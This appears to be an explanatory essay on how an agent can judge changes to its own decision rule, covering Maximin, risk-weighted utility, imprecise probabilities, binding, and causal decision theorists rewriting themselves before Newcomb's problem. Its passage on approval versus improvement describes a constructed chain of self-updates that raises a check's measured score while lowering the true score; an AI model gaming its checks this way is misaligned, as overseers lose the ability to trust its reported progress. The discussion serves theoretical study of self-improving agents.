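# Choosing how to self-improve with a decision rule that may be flawed

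## What makes choosing a self-improvement circular

Self-improvement is a change that an agent makes to itself in order to choose or act better. The agent can be a person adopting a new rule for investing savings, a program editing its own source code, or an idealized agent in a theorem. In every case, the agent has to judge the proposed change with the methods it already has. This causes trouble only when those methods are flawed, because the flaw that needs repair then also affects how the agent judges the repair.

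Philosophers know the problem mainly as the question of which theory of rational choice a person should use to choose among such theories. Researchers on self-modifying machines encountered it in the 2010s, when they tried to prove that a program able to rewrite itself would keep the properties its designers wanted. It is now an engineering problem too. Agents that run on large language models write code, revise prompts and propose changes to their own components. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated check then has to accept or reject each proposal.

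In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it believes and wants, and its decision rule is the procedure it uses to choose. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, models such a rule as a function. It takes a set of options and the agent's attitudes, such as its probabilities for the possible states of the world, and returns the options that the agent may rationally choose. Each option has a utility in each state, which is a number for how good the option would be in that state. A self-modification is an action that changes how the agent will choose later, and the successor is whatever makes those later choices, whether the altered agent or a separate one that it has built. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, doubt that this last distinction is fundamental. For an agent that is part of the world it acts on, its future self is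 another part of that world, and building a successor that shares its goals is much the same task as keeping its own goals fixed.

Under the best-known decision rule, the agent takes an option with the highest expected utility. For an option o and possible states s₁ to sₙ, that is

EU(o) = P(s₁)·o(s₁) + P(s₂)·o(s₂) + … + P(sₙ)·o(sₙ)

where P(s₁) is the probability that the agent gives to the first state and o(s₁) is the utility of taking o in that state.

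Pettigrew finds it natural to choose a decision rule by asking which one best serves the agent's ends, but points out that this is circular. A decision rule is an account of which means to take to given ends, so anyone who grades rules as means already needs such an account. Pettigrew thinks the agent can still test its rule by using it to choose among rules. The rule is self-recommending if it is among the choices it permits, and self-undermining if it isn't. Pettigrew rejects every self-undermining rule, but passing the test doesn't prove much, because even a rule that permits every option passes, and nobody should use that rule.

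### A cautious agent and a bolder successor

Take an agent that always picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Decision theorists call this rule Maximin and trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. The agent knows that tomorrow it will face one choice: 1 unit of utility for sure, or a fair coin toss that pays 3 on heads and 0 on tails. Today somebody offers to replace its rule with expected utility maximization. The successor would take the gamble, because half of 3 plus half of 0 is 1.5, and 1.5 is more than 1. So today's decision looks like this:

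| Choice today | Heads | Tails | Worst case | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the worst-case rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install the successor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The agent sees a 0 against a 1 in the fourth column and refuses to install the successor. Its arithmetic is correct, and it knows exactly what the successor would do. But it faces the same table today as it will tomorrow, because installing a rule amounts to taking whichever option that rule will pick. An agent that prefers the sure thing tomorrow therefore also prefers, today, to remain an agent that takes it, and re-examining its rule brings in no new considerations.

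The rule's caution may be a matter of taste rather than a flaw at these stakes, but it is harder to defend at others. Pettigrew's earlier blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) points out that the rule requires the agent to take £1 for certain over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

The same post has a short proof that Maximin always passes its own test when the agent will face a single decision, even if it does not know which. If some other rule had a better worst case overall, then in the decision problem where Maximin does worst, that rule would have to pick an option that beats Maximin's minimum in every state. But Maximin would have picked that option too, because it has the better worst case, so no such rule can exist.

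The proof covers one decision at a time, and its conclusion can reverse when there are two. Pettigrew describes two gambles, each offered against 1 for sure. One pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. A worst-case chooser declines both and ends with 2, while anyone who accepts both ends with 3 whatever the weather. Suppose a worst-case agent can choose its successor before the gambles are offered, and the successor would think rain as likely as not. The successor would accept both gambles, so the agent would choose it on worst-case grounds, because it guarantees 3 and the present rule guarantees only 2.

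Maximin can also fail to favor any rule. If the agent might face any two-option problem with utilities between 0 and 1, it might face one in which both options have utility 0. Every rule then has a worst case of 0, as Pettigrew observes, so Maximin permits its own use. By the same reasoning, it permits every other rule. The same flaw can therefore lead to refusal, approval or indifference, depending on the decisions the agent expects to face.

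### Approval and improvement

An agent can approve a change that makes things worse by some standard outside the agent, or reject one that makes things better, as the cautious agent does when it expects a single coin toss. Moser and colleagues separate approval from improvement in their formal model. One function records whether the check approves the move from program p to program q, and another gives each program its true score, which need not be computable. They call a check sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them. They prove that, in general, no check that always finishes can be both, because someone can write a candidate program that behaves well if rejected and badly if accepted.

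It is hard to find an outside standard that doesn't already favor one of the rules. Telling the cautious agent that its successor has higher expected utility begs the question, because expected utility is the rival rule's standard. Averaging each rule's results over all possible decision problems has the same flaw. *Self-recommending decision theories* points out that such an average is itself an expected value, with equal probability on every decision problem, so it favors expected utility maximization from the start. The two rain gambles offer a less disputed test, since both parties agree that 3 for sure beats 2 for sure. Even so, Pettigrew does not condemn a rule on that evidence alone, because a rule that does badly in one special sequence might make up for it elsewhere. The standard is less contentious for a program with a definite job, because the program either does the job or doesn't,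 though finding out may take longer than anyone can wait.

Self-improvement can also go through many rounds, with each successor judging the next, and over those rounds an error may be corrected, kept or amplified. Correction is most likely when the faulty part isn't used in the judging. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of a capable automated engineer with poor eyesight. It could still do good work on computer vision, and with almost any goal it would have reason to improve its own vision. They are much more wary of having a machine find good ways to revise its confidence in claims before its designers understand probability theory well. A machine that weighs evidence badly would use the same faulty weighing to compare the candidate methods.

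The cautious agent, offered one coin toss at a time, keeps its error and will turn down the successor in the hundredth round for the same reason as in the first. An error can also grow. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that the check can measure but lowers the true score, so the agent gets steadily worse even though each approval is correct by the measure in use. Their chain proves that this can happen, but how often it happens in real systems remains an open question.

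### Agents that approve their own kind

Whether an error lasts depends partly on which successors an agent will accept. In the theory of self-modifying agents, an agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it can approve a successor like itself in that respect, and reflectively stable if it approves only such successors. *Reflective stability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. A satisficer is consistent because it can approve another satisficer, but it is not stable because it can also approve a maximizer if it expects the maximizer to reach the threshold.

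Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* makes the stronger claim that a satisficer able to rewrite itself will often find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach its threshold, since the maximizer will then find and carry out whatever complicated plan is needed. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she declines them. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, since that meets her target. Her expectation before the toss is therefore the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expectation to exactly 9, so she rewrites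 herself as a maximizer.

Other commenters were not convinced, and their objections depended on how a satisficer is defined. One pointed out that a satisficer that chooses a whole strategy in advance, rather than one move at a time, would plan to decline the 9 and have no need to rewrite itself. Others wanted to build the contentment into the utility function. If ten paperclips are worth no more to Sally than nine, both versions of her expect 8.5, so she has no motive to change. Armstrong agreed that such an agent would not turn into a maximizer, because it already is one, with a capped utility function. The example still holds for the agent Armstrong defined, which values the tenth paperclip but will stop at nine.

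A decision rule can also fail by recommending its own replacement. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call a decision theory that does this in some sense inconsistent. Their example is causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they would cause and recommends switching to a different theory in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. They focus on properties that "tile", meaning that they persist because no agent in a series of successors wants to change them. They add that whether a property tiles always depends on which modifications are available, and that a single property seldom tiles unless the rest of the agent's design supports it.

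None of these terms implies that a decision rule is good. An agent that wants only to make paperclips is a clear example of reflective stability, because it will build only successors that want the same. If an agent's rule is flawed but stable in this sense, the agent will never choose to fix it. An agent with an unstable rule could at least replace it, though Sally's case gives no assurance that the new rule would be better.

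### Approving a successor without knowing its moves

The cautious agent's task was easy in one respect, because it knew exactly what its successor would do. An agent can rarely know that about a successor more capable than itself. This idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell returned it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

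A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that if its programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. To build a machine that played better than they did, they had to give up knowing exactly what it would play. Vinge's principle is the general claim that an agent must usually approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do. A reader objected that the programmers could in theory have worked through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is true, so the principle is about agents with limited time. It also doesn't hold in games so simple that everyone knows the best play.

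The programmers still knew how the machine searched through possible continuations, and from this they concluded, with good reason, that it would play to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a successor's general properties when its particular actions can't be predicted. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows how this differs from forecasting moves. In its example, you assign probabilities to Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecasts for the two players are identical on every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has found something you missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

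This is a problem for the expected utility formula. To value the option "build this successor", the agent must specify the outcome in each state, which depends on what the successor would do there. The standard theory assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that if such an agent knows its future self will choose rationally, it also knows which policy that self will follow. Real agents can plan without knowing this. A driver plans the route to an unfamiliar city and trusts their future self to work out the individual steps. Fallenstein and Soares, whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), conclude that the expected utility framework fails to capture this sort of trust, and they turn instead to agents that reason about their successors by formal proof.

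An agent needs this kind of trust even when it is not building something new. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know what the extra thoughts will be, and would not bother with them if they were likely to be about how to lose. Deep Blue's programmers could judge their machine with minds that did not depend on its code, but an agent that rewrites itself must judge the result using the reasoning it already has. If it reasons badly about how decision procedures behave, it can be confident for bad reasons that its successor will pursue its goals.

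## A risk-averse chooser asked to select its own decision rule

Most cautious people consider more than the worst case. Someone who prefers 1 unit for sure to a coin toss for 3 or 0 might well take the toss if heads paid 10. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory describes this milder caution, and Pettigrew asks whether an agent that follows the theory would choose to keep following it. In most of the cases he works out, the agent would rather leave its decisions to one with a somewhat different attitude to risk. The worst-case chooser facing a single coin toss, by contrast, refused to change its rule.

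### Turning the question into a decision

Pettigrew first treats the choice of a decision rule as a decision problem like any other, with the rules as the options. Each state specifies which problem the agent will face, what the world is like, and which option the agent will take if its rule permits more than one. A rule's utility in a state is the utility of the option it picks there. In a state where the agent faces the coin toss for 3 or 0 and the coin lands heads, expected utility maximization has utility 3 and the worst-case rule has utility 1.

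Pettigrew considers only problems with two options, two states of the world, and utilities between 0 and 1, so four numbers describe each problem completely. The agent does not know which problem it will face. In the main case, it treats every combination of four numbers as equally likely and assumes that learning which problem it faces would give it no evidence about the state of the world.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025), the journal article that grew out of this draft, has the agent choose among "picking strategies" instead of rules. A picking strategy specifies one option for every problem that might arise. For example, a person who leaves orders with a stockbroker without knowing what will be on the market is choosing a picking strategy.

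### Why an expected utility maximizer keeps its rule

For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the answer takes a few lines. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the problems it might face. The expected utility of using a rule is

EU(rule) = P(d₁)·EU(its pick in d₁) + P(d₂)·EU(its pick in d₂) + …

Expected utility maximization picks an option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so each term is as large as it can be and no other rule can have a larger sum. The proof assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on which state of the world is actual. Pettigrew leaves causal and evidential theories, which drop that assumption, for later work.

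Pettigrew and colleagues add that any strategy with a positive chance of picking a worse option ranks strictly lower. The agent therefore approves only successors that choose as it would, except when options tie, so it is reflectively stable as well as reflectively consistent.

The stability extends to the agent's probabilities, including bad ones. In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) imagines Verity, who gives the tennis player Paolini a 1/3 chance of winning a match. Somebody will offer Verity a £10 bet on Paolini at a price she doesn't yet know. If she maximizes expected utility, she will be happy to delegate the decision only to another maximizer who also puts the chance at 1/3. Suppose 1/3 is a poor estimate and a friend with a better one offers to decide for her. Unless Verity treats the friend's opinion as evidence about the match, she will expect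 the friend to bet badly, decline the offer and keep her poor estimate.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

Buchak's theory changes how much each outcome counts. Arrange an option's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. The agent starts with the worst, which it is sure to get at least, and then adds each step up, weighted by a function R of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU(o) = u₁ + R(P(at least u₂))·(u₂ − u₁) + … + R(P(at least uₙ))·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

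R is a continuous, strictly increasing function with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of 1/4, so better outcomes count for less and the agent is risk-averse. Such an agent values the toss for 3 or 0 at 0 + 0.25·3 = 0.75 and the sure thing at 1, so it takes the sure thing.

An agent like this is content with its own rule when it knows exactly which problem it will face, because it wants a successor that will take the option it already prefers. When it is unsure which problem is coming, it can prefer a different rule. *Self-recommending decision theories* gives an example with two equally likely problems, two equally likely states of the world, and an agent with R(p) = p².

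| | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Problem 1, option B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Problem 2, option C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Problem 2, option D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

Faced with either problem, the agent takes A or C. Before it knows which problem it will get, a strategy has four possible results, each with probability 1/4, and the formula gives

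A and C: 3 + (9/16)·1 + (1/4)·2 + (1/16)·13 = 4.875

B and D: 2 + (9/16)·5 + (1/4)·1 + (1/16)·1 = 5.125

So the agent would prefer a successor that takes B and D, the opposite of its own choice in both problems. The large prize of 19 explains most of the reversal. In the second problem alone, the agent has an even chance of 19, and the increase from 4 to 19 gets a weight of 1/4. When the agent considers both problems together, 19 is the best of four results, and the last 13 units of the increase get a weight of only 1/16. The weight changes because it depends on an outcome's rank among all possible outcomes, and uncertainty about which problem the agent will face changes the ranks.

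This change lowers expected utility, since A and C average 8 and B and D average 6.5. A risk-averse agent that replaces its rule does not always become less cautious in practice.

### Instructions for a stockbroker

Pettigrew and colleagues show that the conflict extends beyond Buchak's formula. They start from a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, and theorists developed risk-sensitive alternatives partly to allow it.

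Suppose a woman with these preferences leaves instructions for her stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between a safe £1 million and a stock that pays £5 million unless the company goes bust, which has a probability of 1/11. Otherwise she receives £1 million. An order to play safe guarantees her £1 million, while an order to buy the stock gives her exactly the lottery she disliked, so she orders the broker to play safe. If she would buy the stock when facing the choice herself, she has told the broker to do the opposite of what she would do.

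Suppose she would play safe if she faced the choice herself. We then change the case so that she receives nothing if the broker has no choice to make. Her orders now give her either an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million, and she tells the broker to buy. So whichever option she prefers when facing the choice directly, some uncertainty about what she will face leads her to order the other. (If she is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option usually restores the conflict.) The same construction creates a conflict for any theory that violates the independence principle, which says that a preference between two prospects should stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect.

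The 11% and the 89% were chosen to produce the conflict, so a defender of the theory can fairly ask how often real uncertainty takes that form.

### How far the agent would move

Pettigrew's computations partly answer that question. He takes risk functions of the form R(p) = p^m, where exponents above 1 are risk-averse and exponents below 1 are risk-seeking. The agent gives the first state of the world a probability of 0.3 and treats all problems with utilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then compares its own exponent with others, keeping its probabilities the same.

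| Agent's exponent | Attitude to risk | Exponents it ranks above its own | Ranks neutrality (m = 1) above its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Seeking | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | Seeking | 0.7 to 1.03 | Yes |
| 1 | Neutral | None | – |
| 1.5 | Averse | 1.05 to 1.5 | No |
| 2 | Averse | 1.2 to 2 | No |

Both risk-averse agents would accept a less cautious successor, but neither would accept an expected utility maximizer. The risk-seeking agents would accept an expected utility maximizer and even a slightly risk-averse successor. These numbers support the hope that risk-sensitive agents will convert themselves to expected utility theory, but only for the risk-seeking ones.

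The direction of the change also depends on the problems the agent expects. Pettigrew considers an agent that will be offered a bet paying 1 unit, at a price it does not yet know. Under several spreads of possible prices, an agent with exponent 2 prefers the more cautious exponent 2.1 to its own.

Pettigrew and colleagues ran a wider check, with nine different probabilities for the first state, fifteen exponents from 0.5 to 2 (excluding 1), and twenty-five spreads of utilities. In every combination, the agent preferred some strategy that its own rule forbids, including one that a rule with a different exponent would select. They have no general theorem, so there could be natural kinds of uncertainty under which a risk-weighted agent is content with its rule, and a defender could argue that rational people are uncertain in one of those ways.

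### What repeated choice could do

In these papers, the agent chooses a rule once and its successor never chooses again. The published comparisons are enough to construct an example in which the choice is repeated, but that example is only an illustration.

*Self-recommending decision theories* reports a chain of comparisons for an agent that thinks the two states are equally likely and that it may face any two-option problem with whole-number utilities from 0 to 22. With exponent 2, the agent ranks 1.5 above its own exponent. With 1.5, it ranks 1.4 higher, and the chain continues through 1.3 and 1.2 to 1.1. Suppose the agent adopts the next exponent in each round. At exponent 2, it values the coin toss for 3 or 0 at 0.75. After one round, it values the toss at about 1.06 and takes the gamble it used to refuse. At 1.1, it values the toss at about 1.40, close to the 1.5 that expected utility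 assigns. If the agent's caution was an error, repeating the choice corrects most of it, but Buchak and the defenders of expected utility disagree about whether it was an error.

At a probability of 0.3, an agent with exponent 2 would approve a successor with exponent 1.5, and that successor would approve one with 1.1. But the first agent ranks only exponents from 1.2 to 2 above its own, so it would have rejected 1.1 if offered it directly. An agent that foresaw this might refuse the first change, or look for one that the successor could not revise.

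The path could also lead away from neutrality. The agent buying a bet at an unknown price could first move from 2 to 2.1. Pettigrew does not report what an agent at 2.1 would choose, so its caution might keep growing for many rounds or stop growing almost at once.

### Agents with a range of probabilities

Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence should not have exact probabilities. They represent its opinion by a set of probability functions, for instance all those that put the chance of rain between 20% and 60%. The agent then needs a rule for acting on the whole set. Pettigrew's draft concluded that almost all the candidate rules are self-undermining. The 2025 article reaches that conclusion without qualification for only one of the three rules it examines, Gamma-maximin, under which the agent judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any function in the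 set gives it.

The example, adapted from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in unknown proportion. The agent will choose between two bets and then draw one ball. It is equally likely to be offered bets 1 and 2 or bets 3 and 4.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Bet 2 | £1 | £11 | £1 |
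| Bet 3 | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Bet 4 | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Bet 1 is worth £3.33 whatever the mix of black and yellow, while bet 2 could be worth as little as £1, so the agent takes bet 1. By similar reasoning, it takes bet 4 over bet 3. Now suppose it considers its strategy in advance, when it will face only one of the two choices, each with probability 1/2. Bets 1 and 4 pay a total of £10 whatever color comes up, so the agent expects £5 from choosing them. Bets 2 and 3 pay a total of £12, so it would expect £6 from choosing those instead. Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that the agent must reject choosing bets 1 and 4, the only strategy its own rule allows.

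The two more popular rules are less strict. An agent using E-admissibility rejects an option if every probability function in the set ranks some alternative higher, even if the functions disagree about which. An agent using Maximality rejects an option only if all the functions rank the same alternative higher. An agent using either rule can always find an acceptable strategy among those its rule allows, provided its opinions about the world and about the coming problems fit together in the ordinary way. The acceptable strategies include those that maximize expected utility for one fixed function in the set.

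Other strategies fare worse. Suppose the agent's set contains two probability functions, one giving a proposition X a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The agent will face one of two choices, each equally likely. In the first, it can take £10 for sure or a bet that pays £20 if X is false. In the second, it can take £10 for sure or a bet that pays £20 if X is true. E-admissibility permits either option in each choice. But a plan to take the sure £10 in both has an expected value of £10, and a different plan is better under each function. At a probability of 0.6, taking the sure money in the first choice and betting in the second has an expected value of £11. At 0.4, the reverse plan has an expected value of £11. The agent must therefore reject the plan to take the sure money in both choices. It must also reject a plan to toss a coin in each, which has an expected value of £10 under both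 functions. Under Maximality it could keep both plans, because the two functions do not agree on a better one.

The agent in this example must coordinate its answers to two questions even though it will only have to answer one. A defender of E-admissibility can accept this and say that coordination is valuable. But then the agent's best successor behaves exactly like an expected utility maximizer with one precise probability function, and Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much remains of the idea that its opinions were imprecise. They obtain a similar result for Maximality only under the stronger assumptions that the agent has exact probabilities for the problems it might face and is certain not to meet a tie in expected utility. The draft's harsher verdict came from assigning a probability to how the agent would settle an open choice, which amounts to letting it randomize.

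### What failing the test proves

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that no self-undermining theory of rational choice can be correct. If a theory is correct, the options it forbids are irrational. A self-undermining theory forbids using itself to make choices. If such a theory were correct, it would therefore be irrational to choose by the correct theory, which is absurd. The argument concerns an ideal agent, who can apply the theory without error and without spending time or effort. A busy person may have good reason to use a shortcut instead.

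A defender could reply that the theory was meant only for ordinary decisions, not for decisions about decision rules. This is hard to maintain, because Buchak's theory depends only on probabilities and utilities, and for every choice of instructions there is an ordinary gamble with the same probabilities and utilities. The stockbroker's client, for example, was in effect choosing between Allais's lotteries. A defender could instead let the agent change its probabilities for the state of the world when it learns which problem it faces, even though it considers the two independent. Pettigrew and colleagues admit that this would remove the conflict, but with the serious drawback of giving up the standard way of learning from evidence.

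An agent can miss a sure gain over a series of bets, as the worst-case chooser did with the rain gambles, and still prefer its own strategy. The Pettigrew handout gives an example with R(p) = p³ and an even chance that Paolini wins. The agent will face one of two equally likely sequences of bets. In the first, it is offered a bet that gains 2 if she wins and loses 1 if she loses, then a bet that gains 2 if she loses and loses 1 if she wins. Accepting both would gain 1 for sure. In the second, it is offered the first bet twice, and accepting both would risk a loss of 2. The agent declines every bet, so it misses a certain gain in the first sequence. Yet if it had to choose a plan before knowing which sequence it would face, it would still prefer to decline every bet.

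Passing the test, however, proves little, since even a rule that permits everything passes. The worst-case rule, its opposite (which looks only at the best case) and any fixed mixture of the two also pass. Pettigrew shows that these rules still pass when amended so that they never permit an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. They give conflicting advice, so they can't all be correct. Extreme caution also passes while moderate caution fails, which is a little awkward for the test.

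David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) discusses the same difficulty for methods of predicting from past observations. Lewis calls a method immodest if, when someone uses it to estimate the accuracy of every available method, no rival comes out more accurate. Anyone who trusts a method that is not immodest has a reason to abandon it, because its own estimates favor a rival. Lewis compares such a method to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine the best buy and itself unacceptable. But he also warns that "immodesty is too easy to come by". Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that differ in a single number, lambda, and under certain assumptions exactly one of them is immodest. Sometimes that is the method with lambda equal to 0, which projects the observed frequency into the future. After one toss that lands heads, a person using it would be certain of heads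 on the next. Lewis thought it unreasonable to adopt this method, and took the result as a reason to re-examine the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

### Agents that can bind themselves

Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend itself, and Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, works out when it is fair to expect that it would. Meacham sets aside agents that expect to forget what they know, change their values or give in to temptation. Such agents have good reason to want someone else to make their later choices, and this doesn't count against their decision rule. Even among the remaining agents, he finds cases in which an expected utility maximizer would want a different rule.

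In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many others, so at each offer she does better by accepting. She accepts them all and ends 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. The earlier proof does not apply here, because it covers a single decision and she faces an infinite series of decisions whose results interact.

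If Eve could bind herself at the start, she would commit to some large finite number of pieces. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded in 2004 that her trouble comes from her inability to commit, not from decision theory. Meacham generalizes their reply into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. On this principle, expected utility rules would count as self-recommending after all.

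Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can commit itself faces a different decision problem, and a rule's success there does not excuse disaster in the original one. It would be unfair to blame a rule for Eve's disaster if no rule could avoid it without binding her, but some can. Meacham's example is "cohesive" decision theory, under which an agent should take the act that belongs to the strategy that looked best by its initial beliefs and values. An agent that follows this theory acts as if it had bound itself, so Eve may stop in time if she follows it.

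The same objection blocks an easy defense of the risk-averse investor. Showing that she does well whenever she can leave binding orders with her broker doesn't help if her rule gives conflicting advice when she can't. Although Meacham does not do so, a defender of risk-weighted utility could also use the objection against the argument from self-undermining. Choosing instructions before knowing which problem will come is a different decision from choosing once it has come, so the defender can ask why the earlier preference should overrule the later one. Meacham treats a rule's failure to recommend itself as an initial reason to look for another rule, which is a weaker criticism than the one Pettigrew and colleagues make.

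A risk-averse agent could also settle the conflict by using its rule once, to choose a strategy, and then sticking to that strategy whatever problem it faced. The investor who told her broker to play safe would also play safe when she made the choice herself, even though at that moment she would rather buy the stock.

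## A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself before Newcomb's problem

Pettigrew's proof that an expected utility maximizer keeps its rule assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on the state of the world. That assumption fails if someone studies the agent, predicts what it will do and arranges the world based on that prediction. The agent can then change its circumstances by changing its rule, so abandoning causal decision theory (CDT) is sometimes the best choice by CDT's own standard.

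The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and she has already left.

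Under CDT only the effects of a choice matter, and no choice can now fill or empty the opaque box, so its contents count as fixed. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, and dollars measure utility, then

One box: p·$1,000,000

Both boxes: p·$1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead ranks each option by the value the agent should expect, given that it takes that option. An agent that takes one box has a 99% chance of finding the million, so its expected value is $990,000. An agent that takes both has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so its expected value is $11,000.

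The CDT agent accepts those forecasts. It knows that it will take both boxes, so it puts p at about 1% and expects about $11,000. It takes both because the box's contents are already fixed, so leaving the $1,000 would only make it poorer.

### Rewriting at 7 a.m.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a causal decision theorist that, at 7 a.m., gains the power to rewrite its own code. If the agent will face Newcomb's problem later that morning, and the predictor works from a scan of its code, then the rewrite that CDT recommends depends on when the scan is taken.

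| Time of the scan | Value of a one-boxing successor | Value of a two-boxing successor | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | $990,000 | $11,000 | Install the one-boxer |
| 6 a.m. | p·$1,000,000 | p·$1,000,000 + $1,000 | Install the two-boxer |

If the predictor scans the agent at 8 a.m., she will read the new code, so installing a one-boxer causes her, with 99% probability, to fill the box. The agent can work this out by ordinary causal reasoning. If she scanned it at 6 a.m., she read the old code. She may well have foreseen the rewrite, but nothing the agent does at 7 a.m. can change her forecast. The agent therefore installs a two-boxer or leaves its code alone, and the predictor, who expected this, has probably left the box empty.

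Suppose neither the agent nor its successor knows when the scan happens. A one-boxing successor always gives up $1,000. But if the scan is still to come, it raises the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points, which is worth $980,000. CDT therefore favors the one-boxing successor if the chance that the scan is still to come is more than about 1 in 980.

People can also change what the predictor will find, without editing any code, by talking themselves into one-boxing before it examines them. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that participants in a proper Newcomb problem have plenty of time to think after the prediction, because thinking beforehand might influence it.

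An agent that can't rewrite itself may pay someone to hold it to a commitment. Arbital describes a CDT agent that, before the predictor arrives, pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the boxes are in place, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Its goals and decision theory haven't changed, but it can no longer affect the prediction.

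The agent wants to bind itself in only some of the cases where an act is evidence of a bad outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's problem with a puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would gladly commit itself to one-boxing. It would refuse to commit itself to giving up smoking, because it would lose the pleasure without reducing its chance of cancer.

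### The successor it installs

The agent doesn't have to know which predictors its successor will meet. It wants the successor to take account of the new code's effect on any prediction that depends on that code, and to treat all other predictions as settled. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) states the general result that an agent that rewrites itself at time t installs a rule that will always choose what a causal calculation made at time t would have found best.

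Critics of CDT often call this hybrid Son-of-CDT. Most of these critics favor some form of logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure, including where someone else copies or predicts that procedure. According to Arbital's summary, the hybrid follows logical decision theory for correlations that form after 7 a.m. and CDT for those that formed earlier.

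Soares and Fallenstein use an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself to show how much the timing of a rewrite matters. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself a cooperator, the copy inherits the change, and each gets 2. If the agent and its copy can rewrite themselves only after the copying, each treats the other's rewrite as independent of its own, so neither changes and each gets 1.

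If the hybrid gets another chance to rewrite itself at 8 a.m., it will decline. It could start taking one box even when the prediction rests on a 6 a.m. scan, but by its own standard this would give up $1,000 without changing any prediction. It could also go back to plain CDT, but a predictor who scanned it at 7:30 would have foreseen this and left the box empty, which the hybrid counts as a loss. Its cut-off therefore stays at 7 a.m. permanently. If the agent had first been able to rewrite itself at noon, its successors would always treat five more hours of scans as settled.

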